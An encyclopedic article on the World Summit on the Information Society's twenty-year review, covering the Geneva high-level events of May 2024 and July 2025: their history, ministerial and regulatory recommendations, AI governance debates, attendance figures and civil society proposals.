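# The WSIS+20 High-Level Events in Geneva, 2024 and 2025

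## The summit, its annual forum and the twenty-year review

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a United Nations summit on digital technology and what it could do for development. Governments met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. The name now also covers the follow-up work that UN agencies have done since. The UN General Assembly reviewed that work after ten years and again after twenty. The twenty-year review, WSIS+20, ended in New York in December 2025. Before then, Switzerland and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, hosted two large meetings in Geneva, in May 2024 and July 2025, where ministers, officials, companies and campaigners discussed twenty years of WSIS and what should come next.

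### What governments agreed in 2003 and 2005

Tunisia proposed the summit at an ITU conference in 1998. In Geneva, delegates from 175 countries adopted a Declaration of Principles and a Plan of Action with targets for 2015. Many of the targets concerned basic access to information and communication technologies (ICTs). ITU's *WSIS Forum 2009* (2009) lists targets such as connecting hospitals, libraries and government offices, and bringing ICTs within reach of more than half the world's people.

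Delegates left two disputes for the Tunis summit, one over funding and the other over who should run the internet. The first led to a voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund, but by 2015 the General Assembly was noting the fund's difficulties "with concern". The second was harder to settle. The United States government still controlled the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains such as .com, and Brazil, South Africa and China wanted a multilateral body, possibly ITU, to take over. Some engineers and civil society groups feared that this would invite censorship.

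The World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) set out a compromise on internet governance. Governments left the existing arrangements in place, with companies leading the day-to-day work, but declared policy authority over the internet a sovereign right of states. They also created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) to continue the debate and promised "enhanced cooperation" on internet policy. They never settled how that cooperation would work, and ten years later the UN General Assembly was still recording divergent views on it.

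The Geneva Plan of Action divides the practical work into eleven fields called action lines, numbered C1 to C11. In an annex to the Tunis Agenda, governments proposed UN bodies as facilitators for each line, to bring together the people working in that field. Besides ITU, the recurring names are UNESCO (education, science and culture), UNDP (the UN Development Programme), UNCTAD (trade and development) and ECOSOC (the Economic and Social Council), an intergovernmental body that oversees much of the UN's development work.

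| Action line | Facilitators in the 2005 annex |
|---|---|
| C1 Role of governments and all stakeholders | ECOSOC, UN regional commissions, ITU |
| C2 Infrastructure | ITU |
| C3 Public access to information and knowledge | UNESCO, ITU |
| C4 Skills and training ("capacity building") | ITU, UNCTAD, UNDP, UNESCO |
| C5 Confidence and security | ITU |
| C6 Enabling environment (law, regulation, policy) | ITU, UNDP, regional commissions, UNCTAD |
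| C7 Applications: government, business, learning, health, employment, environment, agriculture, science | A different group for each, always with ITU |
| C8 Cultural and linguistic diversity, local content | UNESCO |
| C9 Media | UNESCO |
| C10 Ethics | UNESCO, ECOSOC |
| C11 International and regional cooperation | Regional commissions, UNDP, ITU, UNESCO, ECOSOC |

ITU has a role in eight of the eleven action lines. The lines date from 2003 and do not mention artificial intelligence, but agencies have since covered it under the existing headings. In July 2025, for example, UNESCO devoted its C10 meeting to the ethics of AI and related technologies.

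### How a facilitators' meeting became a forum

The annual WSIS Forum began as a coordination meeting. In Tunis, governments had asked ITU, UNESCO and UNDP to convene the action line facilitators. The three agencies first did so at the Palais des Nations in Geneva on 24 February 2006. Because they opened the meeting to anyone interested, about 132 people came, according to ITU's *Consultation Meeting of WSIS Action Line Facilitators/Moderators* (2006). From then until 2008, the facilitators ran a "cluster" of separate action line meetings in Geneva every May.

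By 2008 everyone agreed that the cluster needed reform. The facilitators decided to fit it into a single week, then held an open consultation in September on how to do so. The minutes in ITU's *Open Consultation Meeting on the 2009 Cluster of WSIS Related Events* (2008) record two disagreements that still help to explain the Forum. Some participants wanted to organise the week around themes such as food security or open access; others replied that heads of state had endorsed the action lines, so a meeting of officials could not replace them. Participants also disagreed about the name. Some thought "forum" overused and preferred "conference", but somebody pointed out that at ITU a conference is a body that takes decisions. The participants left the name to an online consultation.

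ITU, UNESCO, UNDP and UNCTAD held the first WSIS Forum at ITU's headquarters from 18 to 22 May 2009. It combined high-level panels and workshops with the facilitation meetings that predated it, and the format has changed little since. ITU hosts the Forum and all four agencies organise it. The United Nations General Assembly ended its ten-year review in 2015 with resolution 70/125, which described the Forum as a platform for discussion and for sharing good practice, and asked for it to continue every year. The resolution did not give the Forum any power to make decisions. The Geneva High-Level Events of 2024 and 2025 were the WSIS Forums for those years under a new name, with Switzerland as co-host.

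### The other bodies

Three more bodies come up constantly in WSIS texts, and their powers differ.

UN agencies coordinate their WSIS work through the United Nations Group on the Information Society (UNGIS). Governments asked for the group in Tunis, and the Secretary-General acted quickly. Tim Kelly of ITU wrote in *Report on the consultation meeting of WSIS action line facilitators* (2006) that it already existed.

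The Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), an intergovernmental body under ECOSOC, reviews progress on WSIS each year and drafts a resolution. ECOSOC then adopts the resolution, which informs the General Assembly's work. The WSIS Forum has no equivalent formal route to the Assembly, and some participants in the 2008 consultation were already asking for closer links between the facilitators' meetings and CSTD.

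The IGF is a forum where governments, companies, civil society, engineers and academics can discuss internet policy, an arrangement that UN texts call multistakeholder. It may make recommendations "where appropriate", but governments agreed in the Tunis Agenda that it would be non-binding and have no oversight role. In 2015 the General Assembly renewed its mandate for ten years, so the twenty-year review also covered whether the IGF should continue.

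AI for Good, ITU's AI programme, is separate from the WSIS process and does not stem from the decisions made in Geneva and Tunis. ITU has run the programme's Global Summit since 2017 with more than 40 UN partners. The summit is largely a showcase for useful applications of AI, including robots, in fields such as health and education. In 2024 and 2025 ITU scheduled it alongside the WSIS Forum, and in July 2025 the two shared Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. The reason was probably practical, since ITU is responsible for both and ministers who travel to Geneva for one can also attend the other. This is consistent with ITU's press report for 2025, which attributes the mentions of the WSIS Forum in two AI for Good press releases to the shared location. What speakers said at the summit was not a contribution to the WSIS review unless someone also raised it there.

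### How the review got its mandate

Governments meeting in Tunis had asked the General Assembly to conduct one overall review in 2015. When it concluded that review, the Assembly found that some questions needed longer consultation and that technology was moving fast enough to justify another high-level review. So in resolution 70/125 it called for a further high-level meeting in 2025 to take stock of progress and identify where work should continue.

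The General Assembly set the rules for the review very late, adopting resolution 79/277, *Modalities for the overall review by the General Assembly* (2025), without a vote on 25 March 2025. (The Assembly later gave the date as 27 March, which is when the UN issued the document.) CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on WSIS+20 review modalities* (2025), a summary from a civil society project on digital policy, sets out the main points. The review would end with a meeting of the Assembly on 16 and 17 December 2025. Before that, two co-facilitators would lead negotiations among governments on an agreed outcome document, using states' submissions and CSTD's final report, among other inputs. Everyone else would get informal consultations and some speaking slots in December. A day after the adoption, a group of non-governmental organisations and others published a letter asking for a clear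 timeline, published records and livestreamed negotiations.

In late April the Assembly's president appointed the co-facilitators, Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya and Suela Janina of Albania, both their countries' ambassadors to the UN in New York. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, also in New York, served as the secretariat, as it had in 2015, according to its briefing note for the first preparatory meeting (UN DESA, 2025).

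Neither Geneva event could decide anything for the General Assembly. Member states were to negotiate the outcome under the two co-facilitators, and the Assembly was to adopt it. The draft modalities that the Assembly's president circulated in March 2025 mention the Geneva event only in the preamble, the opening part of a resolution, which gives no instructions. The Assembly looks forward to the event there but assigns it no role. Digital Watch's *WSIS+20 Process*, a guide to the review, lists the WSIS Forums and the IGF's annual meetings among the "other activities" that might supply input. The May 2024 event was even further removed from the decision, because it took place ten months before the review had any rules.

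The two co-facilitators in charge of the draft held a consultation in Geneva in July 2025, where participants had a chance to influence the text by speaking to them directly.

### The Global Digital Compact

In September 2024, between the two Geneva events, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI, as an annex to the much broader Pact for the Future. The Compact addresses many of the same subjects as WSIS, including digital divides and internet governance, and adds commitments on data and the international governance of AI. It also has its own follow-up process, in which a new Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies supports implementation and the General Assembly is to review progress in 2027.

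The Compact did not propose abolishing WSIS, but its timing was a problem. In 2015 the Assembly had scheduled no review beyond 2025, and the IGF's mandate was about to run out. Governments that found two parallel processes wasteful could have let much of WSIS lapse by not renewing it, leaving the Compact's process to take over.

Some organisations feared that carrying out the Compact could make internet governance more state-led. GFMD's *WSIS+20 Review* reports these concerns; GFMD, the Global Forum for Media Development, is a network of groups that support journalism. The fear is understandable, but states also negotiated the WSIS texts, and in Tunis they claimed internet policy as their sovereign right, so the contrast with WSIS is easy to exaggerate. Unlike a new agreement, WSIS had twenty years of practice, with a yearly forum open to outsiders and a set of agencies with standing assignments.

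The alternative to competition was to implement the Compact through the older structures. UNGIS prepared a matrix that matched the Compact's commitments to existing WSIS mechanisms, in effect arguing that the UN needed few new ones. ECOSOC also leaned toward this approach in July 2025, recommending that the facilitators work the Compact's commitments into the action lines, according to CADE's *ECOSOC adopts CSTD draft resolution on WSIS outcomes implementation* (2025).

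ITU and its three partners, which organised the Geneva events, had a stake in WSIS continuing because they would have lost their roles as facilitators and hosts if it had been wound down. Praise for the WSIS framework in the Geneva texts may partly reflect that interest.

### Three kinds of text

ITU published an "outcome document" of the "high-level event" in Geneva, and the General Assembly adopted an "outcome document" of its "high-level meeting" in New York. The documents are easy to confuse because their names are similar, but they have almost nothing else in common.

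ITU's *WSIS+20 High-Level Event 2025 Outcome Document* (2025), issued as a draft, is a compilation of session reports that runs to more than 370 pages. ITU explains in a disclaimer at the front that the organisations responsible for each session submitted the reports and that it accepts no responsibility for their content. A report is therefore good evidence of what that session's organiser thought worth recording, but poor evidence of what the event as a whole concluded and no evidence of what governments agreed.

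At the closing ceremony in July 2025, the event's chair, Solly Malatsi, South Africa's communications minister, presented his summary of the five days. A chair's summary is one person's account, which participants do not negotiate and which binds nobody. It can therefore be clearer than a negotiated text, and a government that disagrees with a line has no need to contest it. ITU placed the summary near the back of the compilation, just before the list of sponsors, so it is easy to confuse the two when quoting them.

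By contrast, states negotiated Resolution 80/173, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), through successive drafts. Towards the end, the co-facilitators used a silence procedure, under which a text stands unless a state objects before a deadline. States did object, and according to Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, the third revision failed over several dozen paragraphs and a compromise version also failed before the Assembly's president stepped in. The Assembly adopted the final text without a vote on 17 December 2025. Its wording is often vaguer than that of a chair's summary because every state had to find it acceptable. It is not a treaty, and states can ignore much of it without breaking any law. But the Assembly can instruct the UN's own bodies, and it did so in this resolution, for instance by making the IGF permanent.

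## The May 2024 event

Switzerland and ITU held the "WSIS+20 Forum High-Level Event" in Geneva from 27 to 31 May 2024. Albert Rösti, the Swiss federal councillor responsible for communications, chaired it. Participants met at the International Conference Centre Geneva for the first three days, then moved to ITU's headquarters. The programme had nearly 200 sessions, according to ITU's *Highlights, Announcements, and Key Outcomes* (2024), along with an exhibition, yoga with India's diplomatic mission and a prize ceremony for digital projects.

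### Panels and participants

The 14 panels for senior speakers, called "Leaders TalkX", took place on the Monday and Tuesday. Their titles closely follow the action lines, with panels on skills, security, ethics and local languages, but no panel was devoted to the media line (C9). Moderators asked each speaker one question, and the speakers usually answered with a prepared statement, so there was little debate. ITU's *High-Level Outcomes and Executive Brief* (2024), which reproduces the statements, therefore reads largely like a set of national progress reports. For example, Somalia's minister described plans for 4,600 kilometres of network infrastructure, and the Palestinian delegate described years of negotiation with Israel over 4G and 5G frequencies.

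The hosts published three different attendance figures, so it is hard to establish how many people came. One is on ITU's outcomes page. The other two are in Switzerland's *Chair's Summary* (2024) and *WSIS+20 Forum High-Level Event 2024* (2024), the paper Switzerland sent with that summary to the ITU Council, a governing body of member states.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4,000 | ITU, page of outcomes | The WSIS event alone: 3,000 on site and 1,000 online |
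| More than 7,000 | Switzerland, paper for the ITU Council | The WSIS event, going by the wording |
| More than 8,000 | Switzerland, chair's summary | The WSIS event and AI for Good together: 6,000 on site and 2,000 online |

The best attendance figure for the WSIS event is 4,000, since ITU counted that event separately and broke the total down. The 7,000 is probably an early count for both events. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who stood in for Rösti at the closing ceremony, also attributed the 7,000 to the WSIS Forum, according to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Closing Ceremony and Chair's WSIS+20 Forum High-Level Event Summary* (2024). The chair's summary adds that "thousands more" joined online, but according to its footnote, the 8,000 already includes remote participants. The hosts also gave the same figures of 160 countries and 500 high-level guests for one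 event and for both together, so somebody probably copied them from one count to the other.

### The ministers' roundtable

Ministers met for two hours on 28 May. ITU grouped their remarks under ten themes: connectivity, inclusion, digital literacy, cybersecurity and cross-border data flows, e-government, electronic payments, the response to COVID-19, regulation, international partnerships and emerging technologies. Most of these are long-standing WSIS topics. The themes mention AI by name only once, with AI ethics as an example of something to regulate.

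ITU then lists six conclusions:

1. The ministers' statements showed a shared commitment to using ICTs for development and inclusion.
2. The WSIS principles and action lines are still a "time-tested reference" for digital discussions.
3. The documents of 2003 and 2005 remain the foundation of global digital policy.
4. The twenty-year review is a chance to update those outcomes and integrate new technologies such as AI.
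5. The WSIS Forum is a proven platform for discussing policy, sharing practice and forming partnerships.
6. WSIS should help to follow up and carry out the Global Digital Compact.

Only the fourth and sixth of the six go beyond praise or general commitment. The fourth leaves open how WSIS would integrate AI. Governments could have added a twelfth action line, rewritten the existing ones or let the agencies continue covering AI under the old headings.

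In the sixth, the ministers were bidding to carry out the Compact, which diplomats were still negotiating and would not adopt until September. Hiroshi Yoshida, a Japanese vice-minister, argued on one of the panels that the Compact should not duplicate existing organisations, and that WSIS, including the IGF, was already in place. Irina Soeffky of Germany's digital ministry argued that the IGF could take on AI without any change to its mandate, since governments had told it in 2005 to identify emerging issues. But a WSIS meeting attracts the ministries that already work with WSIS, so agreement among them was weak evidence of what governments as a whole would accept in New York.

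### AI Governance Day

On Wednesday 29 May ITU held what it called the UN's first AI Governance Day. It was part of AI for Good, whose Global Summit ran for the next two days, but the WSIS chair drew on it in his summary. About 200 people attended the morning session, by invitation or with a paid "Leaders Pass". The session followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard without identifying the speaker, so ITU's *AI Governance Day* (2024) lists the points made that morning without attributing them.

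The opening panel included ministers from Guinea and South Korea, Lane Dilg of OpenAI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and a British official. It held the week's bluntest discussion of severe risk. Panellists warned that AI might surpass human intelligence, and that developers needed ways to control such systems before deploying them widely. They cited Chernobyl, and wanted developers to prove a system safe before release, as drug makers must. They also described a commercial race in which companies put market dominance ahead of safety.

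Participants then split into 20 tables of ten. Their suggestions included an international AI governance agency, taxes on computing power, independent certification bodies and encouragement for whistleblowers. ITU merged the tables' notes and about 150 handwritten cards into three lists covering the state of AI governance, putting it into practice, and inclusion and trust. The lists don't show how many people backed each idea, so some ideas may reflect only one person's view.

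The most technical part of ITU's report comes from briefing notes that it prepared with outside experts before the meeting. They describe an "AI governance paradox" in which the technology for enforcing the law lags behind AI, as the law itself is often said to. For instance, a government can require companies to report large training runs but has only rudimentary ways to verify that one is under way. Reliable safety evaluations were also lacking, and users could get around the limits that developers placed on a model's output.

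One response in the notes is "compute governance", meaning rules on the computing power that AI needs. Training a leading model takes months on specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of energy. Governments can detect and measure this computing power much more easily than data or algorithms. Cloud companies could keep records, check what their customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. However, according to the notes, this approach would miss smaller models, which run on ordinary hardware, and developers might move to countries with less oversight unless governments cooperated.

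In the public afternoon session, six officials set out the main approaches of the time.

| Speaker | Approach |
|---|---|
| Thomas Schneider, chair of the Council of Europe's AI committee | Regulate what AI does in each context, as governments do with engines. The Council's new treaty applies existing human rights to AI and creates no new ones. |
| Juha Heikkilä, European Commission | The EU's AI Act: binding rules according to risk, with checks before high-risk systems reach the market. |
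| Alan Davidson, US Commerce Department | Voluntary commitments from leading companies, followed by President Biden's executive order and a US AI Safety Institute. |
| Shan Zhongde, Chinese industry ministry | AI ethics, with specific standards for fields such as finance, health and transport. |
| Hiroshi Yoshida, Japanese communications ministry | The G7's Hiroshima process: national frameworks that work together without requiring the same measures everywhere. |
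| Dohyun Kang, South Korean science ministry | Testing and measuring AI safety, following that month's Seoul summit. |

All six wanted more international cooperation, but Yoshida and Schneider both said that countries should be free to go about it differently. Emma Theofelus, Namibia's communications minister, told the public session that existing institutions were enough and that governments did not necessarily need new ones, although at least one table in the morning discussions she was reporting on had asked for a new international agency. Mauricio Lizcano of Colombia did raise the morning's worry about racing again in the afternoon, and wanted companies and countries to put safety ahead of winning.

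Carme Artigas, who co-chaired the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, joined by video from Singapore. Her group was converging on scientific advice for policymakers, regular dialogue between governance efforts, cooperation on standards, support for the global South, pooled resources and a coordinating mechanism. The UN later created a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, similar to the first two of these ideas.

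Many governments were at a much earlier stage. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ITU's Secretary-General, said that 85 per cent of the member states that answered an ITU survey had no AI regulations or policies. She did not say how many had answered, so the figure cannot be applied to all 193 members. She also said that it was "the risks of artificial intelligence that keep us all awake at night". The public session on safety and risk, whose speakers included Russell, Dilg and Chowdhury, had half an hour in an afternoon programme of almost four and a half hours.

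### AI on the WSIS panels

On the WSIS side, two of the Leaders TalkX panels discussed AI at length, with different concerns. Sharon Weinblum, who represents Belgium's French-speaking governments in Geneva, gave the most developed argument. She said that 60 per cent of the ten million most visited websites offered content in English and only 3 per cent in French. She argued that language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from this content and so favour what is already common online. When somebody asked a model about new Belgian comics, it gave a vague answer and named an author from another country. If search engines answer questions with such models, she argued, people stop visiting the original sources. Local artists and writers then lose readers and income, and eventually produce less for future models to learn from. Weinblum wanted platforms to promote local work, and developers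 to train on less common languages and disclose their sources.

Maya Plentz of The UN Brief, a news outlet, said that AI companies had paid some large publishers for their articles, but that small publishers lacked the bargaining power to get similar deals. Niraj Verma of India's telecommunications department was much more optimistic. He described a national AI programme worth over 100 billion rupees, which included more than 10,000 graphics processors for start-ups and researchers.

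The ethics panel had one real disagreement, though nobody seems to have pursued it. Kyoung Yul Bae, who heads a South Korean policy institute, thought AI ethics should start from how the technology works, in a neutral way that does not vary by country or community, and only then study its effects in particular places. Ana Neves, a vice-chair of CSTD, started from the UN Charter and human rights law, and wanted people from different cultures to help set the rules. Bae's approach makes a common standard easier to write, but it is hard to see how anyone could identify a harm such as discrimination from the technology alone.

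Grigoriy Borisenko, a Russian deputy minister, presented a voluntary code of AI ethics with more than 360 signatories, and accused a small digital elite of "digital neocolonialism". Iyad Al Khatib, a minister in Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria, called for privacy, transparency and regular audits for bias.

### What the chair made of it

Schneider presented the chair's summary on 31 May. He explained that an ITU Council working group had invited the chair to write one to complement the much longer record of the event.

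Its main point on AI is that regional and international bodies had already launched many initiatives to govern it. ITU's list for AI Governance Day supports this, with 29 multilateral entries, from the African Union to the World Health Organization. The chair also warned of "governance inflation". Following each new process takes staff and travel money, and small and developing countries have little of either. As processes multiply, these countries drop out of the discussions that were supposed to include them. The chair proposed using the WSIS Forum and the IGF as "convergence points", where people could keep up with many processes at once.

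The problem is real, but the remedy works only if the other processes bring their work to the Forum and the IGF, and nothing obliged the G7 or the European Union to do so. If they stayed away, the Forum and the IGF would just be two more meetings. The remedy was also convenient for ITU, which hosts the Forum and had just added its own AI Governance Day.

The chair took up the point about language too. He said that communities whose material is missing from training data could have their heritage excluded from "global knowledge codified by AI", and that many developing countries lack the capacity to build models on their own data. He therefore wanted AI governance linked more closely to the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals that UN members set for 2030, with more emphasis on training and on helping communities use AI for their own development.

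The chair's summary contains almost nothing about severe risks. Schneider, the chair, observed that recent discussions had covered risks "from long-term ones to immediate risks", but his only examples were immediate ones: inequality, jobs, teaching and market monopolies. He did not mention loss of control over advanced systems or safety testing before release, although panellists had discussed both at AI Governance Day, where he had also spoken. The summary also omits that people in Geneva spent part of that week discussing AI that surpasses human intelligence. The most likely reason for these omissions is that WSIS is a development process and governments already had a separate series of AI safety summits.

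### "WSIS Plus"

For the 2025 review, the chair proposed thinking "boldly and widely" about a "WSIS Plus", which he described as a stronger and more developed framework for digital governance and cooperation, fit for an era of rapid and uncertain change in AI. He gave few other details and did not say whether it would need new action lines, a new body or more money, or who would be in charge. He reported "broad agreement" that the existing forums should support the Compact and gain strength from it, but did not otherwise explain how WSIS Plus and the Compact would divide the work.

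The vagueness was probably deliberate. The Compact was unfinished, and a detailed plan from Geneva would have looked like an attempt to pre-empt it. The name "WSIS Plus" also suited both governments that wanted a new mandate on AI and those that wanted the old arrangements to change as little as possible.

Two factual claims in the summary are wrong. The chair said the number of internet users had grown 17-fold, from 972 million in 2005 to 5.4 billion, but the increase is about 5.6-fold. Bogdan-Martin repeated the 17-fold figure in her closing speech.

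The chair was also wrong to say that the texts of 2003 and 2005 did not mention data at all. The Geneva Declaration of Principles calls for the protection of data and privacy, and the Plan of Action promotes the collection and preservation of scientific data. The Tunis Agenda asks everyone involved to protect personal information and data. The chair could have correctly said that these texts contain little about data as a source of economic power and nothing about its use in training AI, which would have been enough to support the argument that WSIS needs to catch up.

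### What civil society asked for

ITU published three statements from civil society alongside the event's official outcomes. The Association for Progressive Communications (2024), an international network of activists, wanted governments to adapt the action lines to growing inequality, environmental damage and the market power of technology companies. It also asked them to treat the internet as a global public resource and to put gender justice at the centre of both WSIS and the Compact.

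The Global Digital Justice Forum (2024), a coalition of more than 30 organisations, was angrier and more specific. It proposed changes to all eleven action lines, including a global agreement to end the weaponisation of AI (C5) and rules on generative AI to protect indigenous communities' knowledge (C8). Under C11 it objected that intellectual property rules, clauses in trade agreements and a lack of computing power were holding back developing countries.

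Global Partners Digital (2024), a company that works on human rights in digital policy, focused on institutions. It wanted governments to renew the IGF's mandate beyond 2025, with sustainable funding. For the review, it asked for deadlines announced well in advance, a public database of all submissions, translation, and money to help people take part.

The chair was closest to all three on participation and human rights. Like the Association for Progressive Communications, he endorsed the São Paulo Guidelines, principles for fair multistakeholder processes that a conference in Brazil had adopted in April, and wanted to link WSIS with the Compact. He acknowledged that a few platforms had become economic powers and gatekeepers, and that marginalised groups often go unheard. This overlap does not prove influence. The Global Digital Justice Forum's statement is dated 31 May, the day Schneider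 announced that the summary was already online.

The chair's summary left out most proposals that would have required anyone to give up money or power. It contains no call to hold companies accountable and nothing on AI weapons, trade rules or access to computing power. Gender appears only in the footnote on attendance. The chair praised the IGF but did not ask governments to renew its mandate. He also left out Global Partners Digital's suggestions for the review, and civil society groups were still making similar requests ten months later, after the General Assembly had settled the rules.

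## The July 2025 event

The WSIS+20 High-Level Event took place at Palexpo from 7 to 11 July 2025, chaired by Solly Malatsi of South Africa. The two co-facilitators of the General Assembly's review came to Geneva for the week, so participants could make requests to them directly, which had not been possible in May 2024.

### The programme at Palexpo

ITU compiled the programme from more than 200 proposals it had collected since November 2024. The programme included 13 Leaders TalkX panels, on 9 and 11 July, and special tracks on subjects such as media, accessibility and smart cities. The track on emerging technologies was mostly about AI, which appears in the titles of 12 of its 15 sessions, and the Universal Esperanto Association had one of the other three.

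Some speaking slots went to sponsors. Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa each had a "spotlight keynote", and South Africa also chaired the event. The United Arab Emirates, another sponsor, presented its blueprint for "AI-native" government.

Official counts of the sessions range from about 200 to nearly 250. The higher figure includes exhibitions, ceremonies and social events, which probably explains most of the difference.

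ITU reported more than 11,000 people on site from 169 countries, including 59 ministers and deputies and 56 regulators. The 11,000 also covers AI for Good, according to ITU's closing announcement, *WSIS+20 High-Level Event 2025 charts path for a sustainable digital future* (2025). However, the introduction to ITU's compilation of session reports gives the same 11,000 for the WSIS event alone, along with 160 countries and 500 high-level guests. The last two figures also appear in the hosts' accounts of 2024, so the introduction probably reuses text from that year. It is hard to tell how many people came for WSIS.

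ITU added two parts to the programme: a roundtable for regulators, who had asked for one, and a digital skills track run with the International Labour Organization. Gitanjali Sah, one of ITU's organisers, described both on the last afternoon, according to the raw transcript in ITU's *WSIS Action Lines Facilitators Meeting, Summary, and Certificates* (2025).

### What the ministers recommended

On 9 July, 56 ministers and deputies met for two hours. ITU arranged its account of the meeting under three topics:

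| Topic | What ministers raised | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| National priorities | Money for infrastructure, technical help, submarine cables, fraud and deepfakes, children's safety | Keep WSIS as the framework for digital cooperation. Hold the WSIS Forum every year after 2025. Keep ITU in the lead. Continue carrying out the WSIS decisions with the UN facilitators. |
| Emerging technologies | The governance, fairness and transparency of AI; security risks from AI, quantum computing and connected devices; satellites; skills | Use ITU's coordinating role and expertise for AI, 5G, quantum computing and space technology. Strengthen WSIS so that policy can adapt faster. Cooperate through the UN on standards and assistance. |
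| WSIS after 2025 | Overlap with the Global Digital Compact | Continue WSIS, with people and development at the centre. Align the Compact with WSIS. Strengthen the existing WSIS structures. |

ITU benefits most from these recommendations. Ministers wanted to keep the Forum, which ITU hosts, and named ITU as leader of the process and coordinator on new technologies. ITU also published the account of the meeting, which attributes no remark to a named minister and records no disagreement. The account reports "unanimous support" for continuing WSIS, but says only that "several" ministers asked ITU to keep coordinating work on emerging technologies. According to the chair's summary, ministers supported a "draft recommendation" on that role, so at least part of the result had been drafted beforehand.

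The ministers may still have agreed with the text. Many of them run communications ministries, which deal with ITU anyway. But the account is weak evidence that governments wanted ITU in particular to coordinate AI governance, a field in which UNESCO and other UN bodies were already active. The recommendation also gives ITU no new powers, since it only encourages governments and others to draw on its help.

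In 2024, ministers had offered WSIS as a way to help carry out the Compact. In 2025, after governments had adopted the Compact, ministers instead wanted it to fit in with WSIS. UN DESA's *Bridging Visions* (2025) reports that participants in a session on 7 July took a similar view and saw WSIS as the natural foundation for implementing the Compact. This was of some importance because UN DESA was the review's secretariat.

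The ministers' firmest statement on AI was that AI-powered cyberattacks "necessitate rules-based regulation". They also wanted countries to act together against deepfakes and fraud. ITU lists these points among the general outcomes but does not say what the rules should require or who should write them.

### The first regulators' roundtable

About 50 regulators of telecommunications and digital services had met the day before. Many complained that outdated laws left them without clear authority over new digital companies, data or AI, and that legislation was slow to catch up.

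The regulators agreed that they could no longer wait to see how a technology turned out before acting. They discussed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, as well as pilot projects and "regulation through data". An ITU official later explained that some regulators publish data about a market before imposing rules on it. These methods suit problems that a cooperative company can correct, but they would do less about AI-powered cyberattacks because attackers do not submit to a regulator's supervision.

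The regulators recommended that governments update their mandates and base new rules on broad goals, such as competition and consumer trust, so that the rules outlast particular technologies. They also wanted closer international cooperation, partly to stop companies from exploiting differences between countries' rules. The gap they described is real, since a sandbox for AI is not much use if its supervisor has no authority over AI, though regulators also have an interest in wider powers. ITU planned to use their comments in guidelines for its annual regulators' symposium, due to open in Riyadh on 31 August.

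### AI on the panels

Salma Abbasi, head of the eWorldwide Group, made the most demanding proposals on the ethics panel, "Moral pixels". She listed six risks: disinformation, bias, surveillance, manipulation, weaker critical thinking and the loss of undigitised local knowledge. She thought voluntary commitments were not enough and wanted enforceable rules, independent audits, human oversight and a way for people to seek redress. She also warned that many developing countries were adopting AI without adequate safeguards, and wanted them to have a say in the standards.

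Jacek Oko, who heads Poland's communications regulator, was more hopeful. He said that making a convincing deepfake had become "alarmingly easy" and that the EU's Digital Services Act could not solve the problem without education. But he told the panel, "Let us not be afraid of AI," and proposed using it as a personal tutor, especially for older people and people with intellectual disabilities or autism. His proposal is in tension with Abbasi's point that dependence on automated systems weakens people's judgement. A tutor that adapts to each learner could help people who struggle with ordinary courses, but they would have to rely on an AI system to learn when AI should not be trusted.

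The speakers also implicitly disagreed over whose ethics should apply. Oko spoke of "universal ethical values". Libya's minister, Abdulbaset Albaour, wanted data protection laws "in alignment with our societal values", and Cuba's Ernesto Rodríguez Hernández quoted a national policy that ties digital education to "the values of socialism". The moderator had asked Albaour whether companies, policymakers or society as a whole should decide the moral framework for machines. In his published text, he called for the government, companies and civil society to work together, which leaves open who decides when they disagree.

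Vanessa Matz, a Belgian federal minister, said Belgium wants to keep an offline alternative to every online public service. The country has also set up an observatory to make the algorithms used in public services more transparent.

On another panel, László Palkovics, a Hungarian government commissioner, predicted that humanoid robots would follow AI agents as the next big platform, much as mobile phones followed personal computers. He wanted Hungary to build them, since "those who can manufacture cars can manufacture anything". According to the moderator's summary, Hungary "is concerned" about this development and how to manage it responsibly. Palkovics's published text promotes Hungarian industry and doesn't mention this concern, though he may have raised it in the room.

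Valeria Betancourt of the Association for Progressive Communications, who moderated the infrastructure panel, wrote in ITU's *High-Level Track Facilitators Session Summaries* (2025) that local communities need international support to build their own language models. She presented this as part of their right to cultural autonomy. The 2024 chair had also worried about communities that AI leaves out, but Betancourt's proposal would give those communities control of the models.

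Other speakers showed how far some countries were from being able to do this. Mozambique's minister, Americo Muchanga, said that 73 per cent of people in his country cannot afford devices or data, only 60 per cent have access to electricity and fewer than half can read.

The AI for Good summit ran from 8 to 11 July. Malatsi reported that it looked in depth at uses of AI for the Sustainable Development Goals and at the importance of standards. He said experts that week wanted standards bodies to make their work compatible and UN agencies to coordinate theirs. Preetam Maloor of ITU, who spoke for the security action line, said a session on AI and trust was not entirely pessimistic.

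### The youth proposals

Malatsi counted 280 participants in the youth track, and ITU more than 300. They asked for three permanent arrangements:

- a WSIS Youth Programme, with training and mentoring in AI and green technology
- a WSIS Youth Grassroots Fund for community projects, open data networks and digital inclusion
- a share in leading the process, with permanent seats where people make decisions.

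They also called for ethical audits of technology and for AI that reflects local needs, and showed AI tools in African languages as examples. The chair reported these proposals but did not endorse them or suggest who would pay. The only request ITU mentions in its highlights is a "strong call" for the youth track to continue.

### Questions for the co-facilitators

The co-facilitators, Ekitela Lokaale and Suela Janina, held an hour-long public session on 9 July and a half-hour one on 11 July. Their "elements paper", published on 20 June, set out possible subjects for the General Assembly's outcome document. Lokaale described the paper as a starting point for debate and said it did not indicate what the final text would contain. Many people had asked for more time to comment, so the co-facilitators moved the deadline from 15 to 25 July. They promised a first full draft by the end of August.

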